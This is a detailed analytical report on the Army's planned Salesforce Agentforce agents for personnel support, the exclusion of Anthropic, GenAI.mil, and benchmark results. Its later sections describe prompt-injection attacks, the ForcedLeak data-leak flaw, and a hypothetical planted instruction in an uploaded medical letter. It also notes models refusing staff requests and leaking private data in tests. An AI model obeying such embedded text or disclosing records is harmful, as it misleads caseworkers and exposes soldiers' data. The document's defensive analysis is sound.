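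In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw no malice in this. Under the majority's reading that wouldn't matter, because the refusals alone could interfere with the agency's work. A military buyer could reasonably worry about such refusals, but they are a weaker reason for singling out one company, because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests.

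On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In November, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing. As of early December, there appears to have been no decision on the request and no settlement.

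### From weapons to personnel records

Anthropic's two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, would not have stopped Claude from answering a soldier's question about a promotion. The exclusion still applies to HRC because the department's designation covers Anthropic as a supplier, not just the disputed uses.

On March 5 the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1. The officer also told them to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defense companies. If HRC's agents ran on Claude, Salesforce would be delivering an Anthropic product to the Army as part of its own product.

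The department made a similar point in court. Lin had noted that the department could stop buying from Anthropic, and it replied that its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal well enough with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic would be in roughly that position if Salesforce supplied Claude as part of Agentforce. The concern is real, because the Army may not know which models its suppliers use. But Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and Lin noted that existing rules provide ways to exclude subcontractors. The department could also ask a supplier which models it uses and specify the ones it will accept.

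When Salesforce announced its authorization on August 5, only the designation under the 2018 law was in force. Lin had suspended the other one in March with a preliminary injunction. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the one under the 2018 law, saying it did not want judges managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

Section 3252 covers only national security systems, and HRC's call center probably isn't one, but the 2018 law has no such limit. Either way, Salesforce would have had a practical reason to disable Claude for everyone, since it offers the same IL5 platform for personnel records and national security systems.

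Contractors can apparently still use Claude on work for customers other than the department. Government lawyers told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation did not prevent this, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The designation also allowed a contractor to use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the department told it not to. A Salesforce programmer might therefore have been allowed to use Claude to write code for Agentforce, but an Agentforce agent could not use it to summarize a soldier's case.

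Those assurances concerned section 3252, so companies can't assume that they also apply under the 2018 law. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a company with a large defense business, stopping might be the easiest way to comply, but doing so would in practice extend the ban to work that the government's lawyers said it didn't cover.

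A win for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit wouldn't necessarily bring Claude back to Agentforce. Lin stressed that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers, and it could keep asking Salesforce to leave Claude out. In January 2026 Hegseth also ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which it buys AI services. Read literally, this would cover purchases of Agentforce agents, in which case Anthropic's two restrictions would be an obstacle even without a designation.

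### The models Salesforce offers instead

Collins, who runs Missionforce, told DefenseScoop that customers have "very strong opinions" about models and that his job is to make their choice work. The September partnerships with OpenAI and NVIDIA are meant to supply what Salesforce calls "U.S.-origin models".

The OpenAI integration was still a plan. Salesforce wrote that OpenAI's most advanced models "will integrate" with its applications for government agencies through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon service that runs models from several developers. Government staff would also be able to open Missionforce data and start its procedures from ChatGPT, and the Policy Engine would use OpenAI's models too. Salesforce gave no dates and didn't say at which impact level the models would run.

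NVIDIA's models are meant for customers who want a model trained on their own data. Salesforce plans to adapt some of them for Missionforce Operations, a product for back-office work such as procurement and invoice audits. The product can run on networks with no outside connection.

Missionforce Foundry, the December platform for training and running models, works with open-weight models inside an agency's own authorized security perimeter, including on isolated networks. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers learned in training, so that customers can run and modify the model themselves. Foundry uses NVIDIA's Nemotron models, according to EconoTimes.

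| Supplier or product | What Salesforce has announced for defense and other government customers | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy setting that could restore its models | Disabled in the IL5 version |
| OpenAI | Models for government applications and the Policy Engine, and access to Missionforce from ChatGPT | Planned, with no dates |
| NVIDIA | Models adapted for Missionforce Operations and other products | At least partly planned |
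| Missionforce Foundry | Training and running open-weight models inside the customer's perimeter | Introduced, with no named defense customer |

Foundry would partly solve the problem the department said it had with Anthropic. Once an agency has its own copy of an open-weight model, the developer can't withdraw or change that copy. Anthropic couldn't do this to a copy of Claude on the department's systems either, according to evidence the government didn't dispute. The larger difference is that an agency can retrain an open-weight model that refuses a legitimate task, but would have to ask Anthropic for a new version of Claude.

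Open weights do much less to address the department's other complaint, that it can't tell what a model might do. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. This is largely true of a Nemotron model too, since an engineer can inspect all of its parameters and still not know why it gave a soldier the wrong deadline.

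Salesforce has published one test result for Foundry, from a joint test with an unnamed federal science agency. After two hours of training, a Nemotron model's accuracy at detecting wildfires in satellite images rose from 26% to 88.4%. That is a large gain for so little training, though the model was still wrong about one time in nine. The result is weak evidence of how well such a model would handle Army regulations, where the answer to a question may depend on a single exception.

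Salesforce has not said publicly which model HRC's agents will use. The attestation rules out Anthropic's models. OpenAI's are a plausible guess, because Salesforce already uses them in the commercial version of Agentforce. But in September, six weeks after announcing the IL5 authorization, Salesforce was still planning to bring OpenAI's models to its government applications. Either the IL5 version started with other models, or those plans concerned newer OpenAI models or different applications.

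HRC needs to know which model the agents use, even if the public doesn't, because two models can give different answers to the same question from the same documents. If Salesforce replaced the model after HRC had tested the agents, HRC would have to test them again.

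## GenAI.mil and other AI agents in the department

HRC's staff can use AI agents without waiting for Salesforce. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. They have been able to build their own agents there since March 2026.

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) runs GenAI.mil under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. All the military services except the Coast Guard have adopted it. Some Pentagon employees suspected that the pop-up inviting them to try the portal was a cybersecurity test. Posters and an email from Hegseth assured them it was genuine, as Lopez (2025) reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*.

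Google's Gemini was the only commercial model family on the portal until August 31, 2026, when the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. All three have IL5 clearance, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). One official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work", according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent filling out travel forms as an example use.

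### How many people use it

The portal passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By September 2026 it had 1.7 million users, about 500,000 of whom seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, according to James Mazol, Michael's deputy, cited in Harper's (2026) *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*.

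Other official figures conflict with these. In June, Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", DefenseScoop reported. He probably meant everyone who had tried the portal. By late May, the portal had processed 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 350,000 a day since the launch, far too few for 1.5 million daily users, even if traffic was growing quickly.

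The same week Mazol gave his figures, the department's top AI officer said the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). That is more people than Mazol said had ever used it. The larger figure may count sign-ins rather than people, or count people twice if they use two models.

### Agents that staff build themselves

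Google added a tool called Agent Designer to the portal on March 10, 2026, according to *Gemini for Government*, an announcement by Google vice president Kelly (2026). An employee describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool asks questions before building the agent. The employee can give the agent source material and share the finished agent with colleagues. For instance, a clerk who writes award recommendations could supply the regulation and a few good examples, tell the agent which details to ask for, and share it with the battalion's other clerks.

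The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* lists uses such as producing after-action reports, turning images into memos and building applications to analyze financial data. In less than five weeks, staff built more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is an average of about 11 sessions per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. A popular agent could account for thousands of sessions, so many of the others were probably experiments that their makers soon abandoned. By late June the department counted "hundreds of thousands" of agents, according to CDAO (2026).

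Many of these are agents only in a loose sense. Some of the most popular draft standard staff documents, which a chatbot with saved instructions could also do. ChatGPT Mil's "custom GPTs" similarly let people save instructions to reuse. The count of 103,000 is therefore a poor measure of how much work the department has handed over to software that takes actions.

CDAO has started releasing ready-made agents as well. In June it also moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for defense policy, onto the portal, so HRC's specialists can already search policy with AI, one of the jobs Salesforce's agents are supposed to do. Retired soldiers and soldiers' spouses don't have this access unless they also work for the department. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, linked the demand for AI to staff losses under the government's deferred resignation program, telling a conference that the department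 had "lost some really, really good people", DefenseScoop reported in April.

### Time savings and errors

CDAO says GenAI.mil has cut "many tasks from months to days", but it doesn't identify the tasks or explain how it measured them. Glassman described an understaffed team that owed Congress a report. He told them to use GenAI.mil, and about a week later they said it was their best report in five years, according to Elodie Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. The department sent Congress around 1,400 reports in 2020, many of them repetitive, so help with drafting could save a lot of work. But the team was praising its own report, and it's unclear from his account whether anyone checked it for mistakes.

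None of these accounts gives an error rate. Breaking Defense reported that Robert Malpass, a deputy chief at CDAO, praised the office's test team for working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI workflows, but he gave no results. The department official who spoke to the site pointed instead to the IL5 authorization, which covers only security.

In 2024, before the portal existed, the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, recommended that CDAO publish a plan for creating performance measures for the department's AI goals. The CDAO official who replied neither agreed nor disagreed. Hegseth has since ordered CDAO to track both usage and "mission impact", and to base future funding mainly on those results. Usage is much easier to count than mission impact, which gives offices a reason to report large numbers of users and agents whether or not the work has improved.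 The Navy has begun an "AI Efficiency Challenge" with a four-step method for documenting gains.

### The task force at Fort Bragg

In May 2026, CDAO set up the GenAI.mil Task Force, a 180-day pilot led by an Army captain and an Air Force captain, according to Elodie Collins's *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (2026). The task force places technical experts in military units to find where AI could help. By July, members had worked at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, with the 82nd Airborne Division and its parent formation, the XVIII Airborne Corps, and had begun putting agents into their daily work.

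The claim that this cut workflows "from days to minutes" comes from a LinkedIn post by Michael's office. Elodie Collins's account of the post doesn't name the workflows or give before-and-after times. An intelligence battalion in the 82nd has also built its own AI tools, according to DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*, so not every AI project in the division is the task force's work.

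An expert who sits with a unit can at least change an AI agent's instructions the same day, which addresses a problem XVIII Airborne Corps had with Donovan, an AI product it tried earlier. The corps found that Donovan learned little from its users because it couldn't recall earlier work without prompting. Donovan also didn't get better because the program that paid for the licenses couldn't fund improvements, according to *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, published by the Army War College.

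### A general assistant or an agent in the case system

GenAI.mil and the planned HRC agents can both summarize a document or explain a rule. They differ more in who controls the agent and who sees its mistakes.

| | GenAI.mil | HRC's planned Salesforce agents |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Department staff and contractors | HRC's staff, soldiers, veterans and families |
| Who writes the instructions | The employee, or a colleague who shared an agent | Whoever sets up the agents for HRC, before launch |
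| Data within reach | Files that users supply, the web and a policy library | HRC's case records and approved Army sources |
| Typical result | A draft, a summary or an analysis | An answer, a case summary or a routed case |
| Who sees a mistake first | Usually the employee who asked | The soldier, if the agent answers directly |
| Who answers for it | The employee who uses the draft, and the chain of command | HRC, even if no employee saw the answer |

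Suppose a specialist at HRC uses GenAI.mil to explain a promotion rule to a sergeant. She uploads the regulation, reads the draft and sends it under her own name. If she uploaded last year's version, the answer will be wrong, but she might notice, and the sergeant knows whom to ask. The Salesforce agent would find the regulation and the sergeant's case without her help, which would be faster and possible at any hour but would remove the person most likely to catch the error.

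Staff-built agents are harder to keep up to date than HRC's would be. Officers change jobs every few years, and an agent that a captain built and shared may keep using an old regulation long after the captain has left. No central team could check the hundreds of thousands of agents by hand. HRC would have only a few agents to maintain and could correct a rule for everyone at once, but until it did, the same mistake could reach thousands of people.

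Both routes also need computing power. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, told a conference in September that the spread of AI into every product "scares me, mainly because of capacity", Harper reported. He wants the department to match the size of the model to the task. Matching them is easier for a command with a few known tasks, such as summarizing cases, than for a portal where a user might ask for anything.

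### The claim to be first

Before the August announcement, Kendall Collins of Salesforce told reporters that "we're the first ones, as a commercial software company," to bring an agent platform with a commercial record into national security, according to DefenseScoop. Taken at face value, this is wrong, because Google had introduced Agent Designer on GenAI.mil almost five months earlier. By mid-April, Google's agents had an authority to operate at IL5, which is a later step than the provisional authorization Salesforce was announcing.

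The claim fails even with the condition about a commercial record, because the department's tool is a version of one in Google's Gemini range. Microsoft and ServiceNow could also have preceded Salesforce. Both had IL5 approval for other cloud products well before 2026, but that doesn't establish when their agents could handle IL5 data, because a company can add agents to a product years after its first approval. Google's earlier tool disproves the broad version of the claim regardless of those dates.

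Salesforce may still be first in a narrower sense, because HRC's agents would work inside a customer records system and answer people outside the department, while Agent Designer is for the department's own staff. ServiceNow, whose workflow software the Army also licenses, is an obvious rival for that claim, and Collins did not compare the two companies. He would also have to mean first to be authorized, since no HRC agent appears to have gone live.

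### Rules for agents

In the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Hegseth set out seven leading projects on January 9, 2026, including GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents. He required a first demonstration of each within six months. Enterprise Agents is to produce a "playbook" for building and deploying agents quickly and securely in office work, but Hegseth did not require CDAO to make it public.

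The strategy strongly favors speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems don't behave quite as intended. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The board could therefore waive an internal testing rule for HRC's agents, but not the Privacy Act or the binding requirements that *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) finds in the 2026 defense authorization act.

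Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. That deadline makes sense for drafting memos, where an employee can compare the new model's work with the old one's. But for an agent that tells soldiers about their benefits, a month may not leave enough time to repeat the accuracy tests. The department is considering AI agents to speed up software approvals, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*.

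On June 5, President Trump added rules for national security agencies across the government in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). AI systems must be reliable and "controllable", which means they can be monitored and corrected when necessary. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use and for protecting privacy. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that the memorandum keeps human accountability but drops the layers of review its predecessor required before deployment. According to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum leaves accountability to the chain of command instead of outside regulators.

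Neither Hegseth nor Trump specified which records an agent may open or which actions need a person's approval. According to Breaking Defense, a person using GenAI.mil is "supposed to review" a draft before submitting it, which is an expectation rather than a technical barrier. Trump ordered a more detailed policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, or by early September, but it does not appear to have been made public by early December.

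That policy might not cover the agents in HRC's call center, because the center is probably not a national security system. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets separate rules for other federal systems. It requires testing and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or access to government benefits. A case summary might meet that definition if a specialist relied on it to refuse an insurance claim, but an agent that gives out opening hours is very unlikely to.

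### What the department must disclose

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 edition lists about 3,600, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop. The Advancing American AI Act exempts the Defense Department, as the department confirmed in CDAO's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024). CDAO also promised there to identify uses that could affect people's rights or safety and to manage their risks.

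The exemption covers routine personnel work as well as weapons. If the Department of Veterans Affairs used an agent to answer questions about a veteran's records, the department would normally have to account for it in the inventory. HRC could use a similar agent for the same veteran without listing it. The veteran could check the inventory for the Veterans Affairs agent but might not learn much, since OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies group many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products together.

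The Army must still publish a Privacy Act notice for each system of records, describing the kinds of people and data it covers. In that notice, the Army can explain why HRC holds a soldier's medical documents without mentioning that a language model summarizes them. The exemption does not prevent HRC from publishing a list of its agents, with the tasks each may complete and the office responsible for it.

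## What tests of Salesforce's agents have found

Neither the Army nor Salesforce appears to have published a test of HRC's agents. The closest evidence comes from companies that use Agentforce and from benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Salesforce produced most of this evidence, though its researchers report failures more openly than its marketers do.

### CRMArena-Pro, the 2025 benchmark

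Companies rarely let outsiders see their customer records, so *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on two companies invented by Salesforce's researchers, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. The researchers filled two ordinary Salesforce systems with about 84,000 made-up records and gave the agents nineteen kinds of task, such as routing a support case or answering a question from the company's help articles.

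Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of nine models, completed 58% of the tasks at the consumer company when it had all the information at the start. In longer conversations, where another language model played the customer and gave out the details gradually, Gemini's success rate was 30% at the same company and 35% at the other. The researchers read 20 of its failures and found that in nine it hadn't obtained all the information it needed. A soldier who writes only "my bonus is wrong" would pose the same problem, because the agent has to find out which bonus he means.

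In single exchanges, Gemini succeeded on 83% to 90% of tasks that required following a set workflow, which resemble HRC's case routing. It succeeded on only about 35% of tasks that required finding and interpreting text, which resemble policy look-up. The 35% figure may be somewhat low, because the researchers graded some answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer.

Huang and colleagues also asked the agents for information they should have kept private, such as other customers' phone numbers and internal pricing rules. No model refused more than 3% of these requests. When the researchers added an instruction to protect confidential information, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% of them, but its success rate on ordinary customer questions fell from 39% to 33%. With that instruction, GPT-4o mini refused most often but still answered more than a third of the requests.

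The result is good evidence that HRC shouldn't rely on a written instruction to stop an agent from showing one soldier's file to another soldier. It doesn't predict how often HRC's agents would leak a record, because the tested agents could query the whole database, and an Agentforce customer can prevent that with permissions.

All nine models are now old. Huang and colleagues kept the same headline figures when they published the work in a journal in 2026, so the later date doesn't make the results current.

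### Results for newer models

On December 2, 2026, Salesforce researchers released a new test in which agents also have to change records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen models on 555 tasks, but did not include the most capable models on sale that month. An agent passes a task only if it meets every condition the researchers set, which can cover its actions, the details it enters, its reply and the final state of the records. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 84%, and the two weakest models scored 64%.

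The rise from 58% to 84% overstates the progress. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025, scored 64% on the new test, while GPT-4o mini scored only about 20% on the old one. The new tasks are probably easier because the agent gets ready-made tools and handles one kind of job at a time. Agentforce works the same way, so the new test is the better guide to what to expect at HRC.

Customer support, the area closest to HRC's work, was by far the hardest of the nine that Banerjee and colleagues tested. The models averaged 56%, and the highest score, 68%, came from a small model that ranked twelfth overall.

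Some of the failures would be hard for a customer to notice. In one case, an agent took the right kind of action and gave a suitable reply, but it processed a $15.50 purchase twice, so the customer received 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across all sixteen models, 650 attempts had an acceptable reply but failed the task, about one in ten of the attempts in which the researchers checked the reply.

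The agents were also inconsistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed an average of 86% of the tasks over three rounds, but only 78% of them in all three. A soldier who made the same request on two days could get different results. Salesforce introduced Agent Script, its language for fixed rules, partly to deal with this.

In most failures, the agents left the task unfinished. On tasks that included a prohibition, such as leaving a certain record alone, the agents respected it in 91% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 67%. The software blocked some of the forbidden actions in the 9% of attempts that violated the prohibition, so not all of them would have done damage.

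Salesforce has also built its own model for this work. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models further on simulated business conversations. Salesforce plans to offer Nemotron models to defense customers, though it hasn't said that HRC will use Koa. On 97 tasks from what looks like an earlier version of the same benchmark, Koa scored 87%, compared with 79% for the original Nemotron and 91% for GPT-5.5.

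Koa did no better than the original at customer service, where both scored 77%. But the published percentages imply that there were only 13 customer service tasks, so a single task would change the score by almost eight points. A separate test, using requests that people had labeled with the right answers, is more informative. Koa chose the right tool 97% of the time, but it chose the right tool with the right details only 85% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. At HRC, getting the details wrong might mean looking up the wrong case for the right soldier.

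Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), an independent run of a test that ServiceNow developed, found that the best model completed 51% of the tasks in July. Human resources was the hardest area, at 26%. The tasks are long. In one, the agent has to create a folder with four audit documents, share it with two auditors until a set date, update two incident reports and delete an old file. An agent fails the whole task if it misses a single check, though the best model passed 79% of the individual checks.

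HRC's planned tasks are mostly shorter than that, and newer models have come out since July. The result is a stronger argument against having agents carry out whole personnel procedures than against having them answer questions. It also suggests that HRC loses little by going without Anthropic's models, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash by only one point, and a Google model won Salesforce's December test.

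Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 tasks in a widely used customer service test. Small differences between models' scores therefore mean little. HRC would learn more from testing agents on a few hundred of its own past cases than from any of these rankings.

### What "resolved" means

The longest public record of Agentforce in use comes from Salesforce's own help site, which has used it since October 2024. According to ITWeb, Salesforce reported in July 2025 that the agent resolved 85% of queries and passed 5% to a person. Salesforce's figures don't always agree. Tableau, which Salesforce owns, gives "more than 85%" in one sentence and "nearly 80%" in the next. For the Japanese version of the site, Salesforce's *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started* gives 77%.

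By July 2026 the agent had handled 4.3 million inquiries and, by Salesforce's count, resolved 70% of them. Carter (2026), in *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard*, points out that the company gave no time period for this figure and that no independent party has audited it. The rate may have fallen because customers asked harder questions, or because Salesforce changed what it counts.

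Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handover to a human. It separately counts cases where the customer confirms that the agent solved the problem. The first measure counts a case as resolved if the customer believes a wrong answer and leaves, and it can do the same if the customer gives up. Other companies make similar assumptions. Microsoft, for example, counts some sessions as resolved when the user never replied.

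By that measure, a conversation in which an agent misinformed a soldier about transferring her education benefits would count as resolved.

Salesforce has a better measure of the agent on its own site. Stauber, a senior director at the company, says his team writes realistic questions and agrees with experts on what a relevant, correct and complete answer must contain. An AI model then grades the agent's replies. The agent passed 60% of these tests in October 2025 and 76% in the latest round he reports. A failed answer may be incomplete rather than wrong, and some failures turned out to be the grader's mistakes. The tests cover only the first reply in a conversation. Even so, the 60% pass rate came a few months after Salesforce was advertising 85% resolution, so the two measures can differ widely.

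Stauber's team repeats the test twice a month and releases a new feature only if it does at least as well as the existing agent. The method would suit HRC well. HRC could repeat the test whenever Salesforce changed the model or the Army changed a regulation, with its own specialists writing the questions. The specialists would also need to grade a sample of the answers by hand, because an AI grader could get a rule wrong in the same way as the agent.

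Support cases at Salesforce fell by only 5% after the launch, ITWeb also reported. If demand was growing, the agent may have prevented more cases than that. But without the agent, many of its users would probably have searched the help pages rather than contacted a human. HRC should likewise expect many new conversations and a much smaller drop in calls.

### When an agent hands over to a person

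A low handover rate, the share of conversations an agent passes to people, is not always a good sign. Salesforce's agent passed on 26% of conversations at launch and 5% by July 2025, according to *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations*. VentureBeat instead reports that Salesforce raised the rate from 1% to 5% to serve customers better. Both accounts can be true if the rate first fell to 1% and Salesforce then decided that was too low. Elsewhere, Salesforce puts the rate at 4%, calls it "purposeful" and writes that it doesn't aim to lower it.

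That was a sensible correction, and HRC has even more reason to make handovers easy, because a soldier who gets a bad answer may miss a promotion board before the next day, when a Salesforce customer could usually try again.

### Reports from other customers

Salesforce's customers also report good results, though Salesforce itself published most of the figures. Telepass, an Italian road toll company, handles 40,000 conversations a week with Agentforce and resolves 87% of them without human staff. PenFed, an American credit union, expects to save $1.6 million a year, but its AI listens to calls and helps human staff. Carter notes that none of the customers she reviewed breaks down its figures by type of question or by how often people came back with the same problem.

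Florida Prepaid, a college savings program, is the most useful example for HRC. Its voice agent started with 10% of calls and now greets 75% of callers during business hours. The agent uses only public information, so a caller might get a wrong answer but couldn't get someone else's account details.

The tests support Ryan Von's early verdict, quoted by Military Times, that the commercial version handled routine requests better than complex ones. He was judging demonstrations from late 2025, so his review is weak evidence about the current models. But Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern a year later, with every model scoring 5 to 27 percentage points lower on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. It is safer to ask an agent which form to use than whether to take an assignment or wait for the next board.

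### How small error rates grow

Nobody has published an error rate for HRC's agents, so the rates in the following table are assumptions. The first volume, 225,000 conversations a month, is roughly the sum of the Army's older contact figures. The second is Salesforce's projection, which is probably far too high.

| Assumed share of conversations with an error | Errors at 225,000 a month | Errors at 55 million a month |
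|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 225 | 55,000 |
| 1% | 2,250 | 550,000 |
| 5% | 11,250 | 2,750,000 |

Even with simple questions, errors can affect 5% of conversations when each conversation has several replies. If each reply has a 99% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance that all five replies in a conversation are right is 0.99^5, or about 95%. In practice, one misunderstanding may spoil several replies in a row, which would concentrate the errors in fewer conversations.

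Most errors would be harmless. If one error in a hundred made somebody lose money or a benefit, or miss a deadline, a 1% error rate over 225,000 conversations would harm about 22 people a month, few enough for HRC to fix their cases if it could find them. Over 55 million conversations, the same rates would harm 5,500 people.

Under the same assumptions, one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious error, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. To find these errors, HRC would have to check far more of the conversations in which mistakes do the most harm, such as those about benefits, separations and promotion boards.

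Handovers also grow with volume. If agents passed 4% of 55 million monthly conversations to people, HRC's staff of about 3,000 would receive 2.2 million handovers a month, or roughly 35 each per working day. That monthly total is almost ten times the number of contacts the Army has reported in the past. At 225,000 conversations, the same 4% would be only 9,000 handovers, and the agents would reduce the staff's workload. If the volume came close to Salesforce's projection, HRC would be under pressure to make specialists harder to reach.

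### Text from outsiders and the ForcedLeak flaw

Someone can also mislead an agent on purpose. A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to read as a single stream of text, and it can't reliably tell the two apart. It may therefore treat a sentence in an email or an uploaded document as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The danger is greatest if the agent can also see private data and send it out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". He argues that the only reliable defense is to remove one of the three parts, usually the way out. He thinks filters that catch 99% of attacks aren't enough. That rate might be very good for ordinary mistakes, but attackers can keep trying until they find the other 1%.

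The security company Noma Security found a flaw of this kind in Agentforce, named it ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaw could have let attackers steal customer records from Salesforce customers who had switched on a feature that collects sales inquiries through a website. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity score as 9.4 out of 10, which counts as critical.

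Salesforce fixed the flaw on September 8, six weeks after the report, and Noma made it public later that month, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. In Willison's terms, this closed a route for data to leave, which is a stronger fix than teaching the model to recognize suspicious text, but it doesn't protect routes the patches don't cover.

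In April 2026, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* recorded new findings about flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The OECD's monitor classified them as an incident rather than a hazard because someone had used the flaws to extract data despite earlier patches. Researchers also extract data when they demonstrate a flaw, so the classification doesn't prove that criminals stole anything.

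These findings concern the commercial product, but the IL5 version presumably shares much of its software. The IL5 assessment covers the security of the cloud service, and DISA's published requirements include no specific test for prompt injection. HRC receives messages and documents from millions of people outside the Army, though it doesn't collect sales inquiries.

### Official guidance on agents

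In 2026 the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, with their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on April 30 and CISA (2026) the next day. The guidance is advisory, and HRC can depart from it without anyone's permission.

The agencies warn organizations not to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and tell them to start with low-risk tasks, according to TechInformed. The agencies say that until testing methods improve, organizations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly", in a passage quoted by the software vendor TinyFish. They want organizations to prioritize containing and reversing mistakes over efficiency. The guidance focuses on systems of several agents working together,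 according to the law firm Reed Smith, so some of it may not apply to HRC.

The advice to start with low-risk tasks does apply to HRC. Salesforce has promoted HRC's agents for work with case histories, which are sensitive. HRC could follow the advice by starting with questions about published policy, as Florida Prepaid did, and giving the agents access to personal records only after that had gone well. Neither Salesforce nor the Army has said in what order the agents will take on tasks.

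### What the promised safeguards would catch

Salesforce has promised three measures that each address part of the problem: HRC's agents will use only preapproved data, they will follow prescribed workflows, and specialists will decide sensitive matters.

| Safeguard | Risks it reduces | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Preapproved data | Answers based on unofficial sources, and leaks of records that the agent can't open | Outdated policies, and misleading text in documents that people send to HRC |
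| Fixed workflows | Unauthorized changes, and data sent to outside addresses | A permitted action on the wrong case, and a badly worded or false reply |
| Human decisions | Wrongful refusals of benefits | Gaps in the summary a specialist reads, and answers that no specialist sees |

Data from a preapproved source can still contain unsafe text. Suppose a man claims an insurance payment and uploads a letter that appears to come from his doctor. The letter includes an instruction for the AI model to describe the injury as already verified. Because the case file is an approved source, the agent reads the letter and may repeat the claim in its summary.

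Blocking untrusted web addresses wouldn't help in this example, because nothing has left the system. A fixed rule would help more if it took the verification status from a field that only staff can change, as would having a specialist open the letter before approving the payment. Requiring staff to read the documents only before refusing a claim would miss this case, because the false summary leads to an approval.

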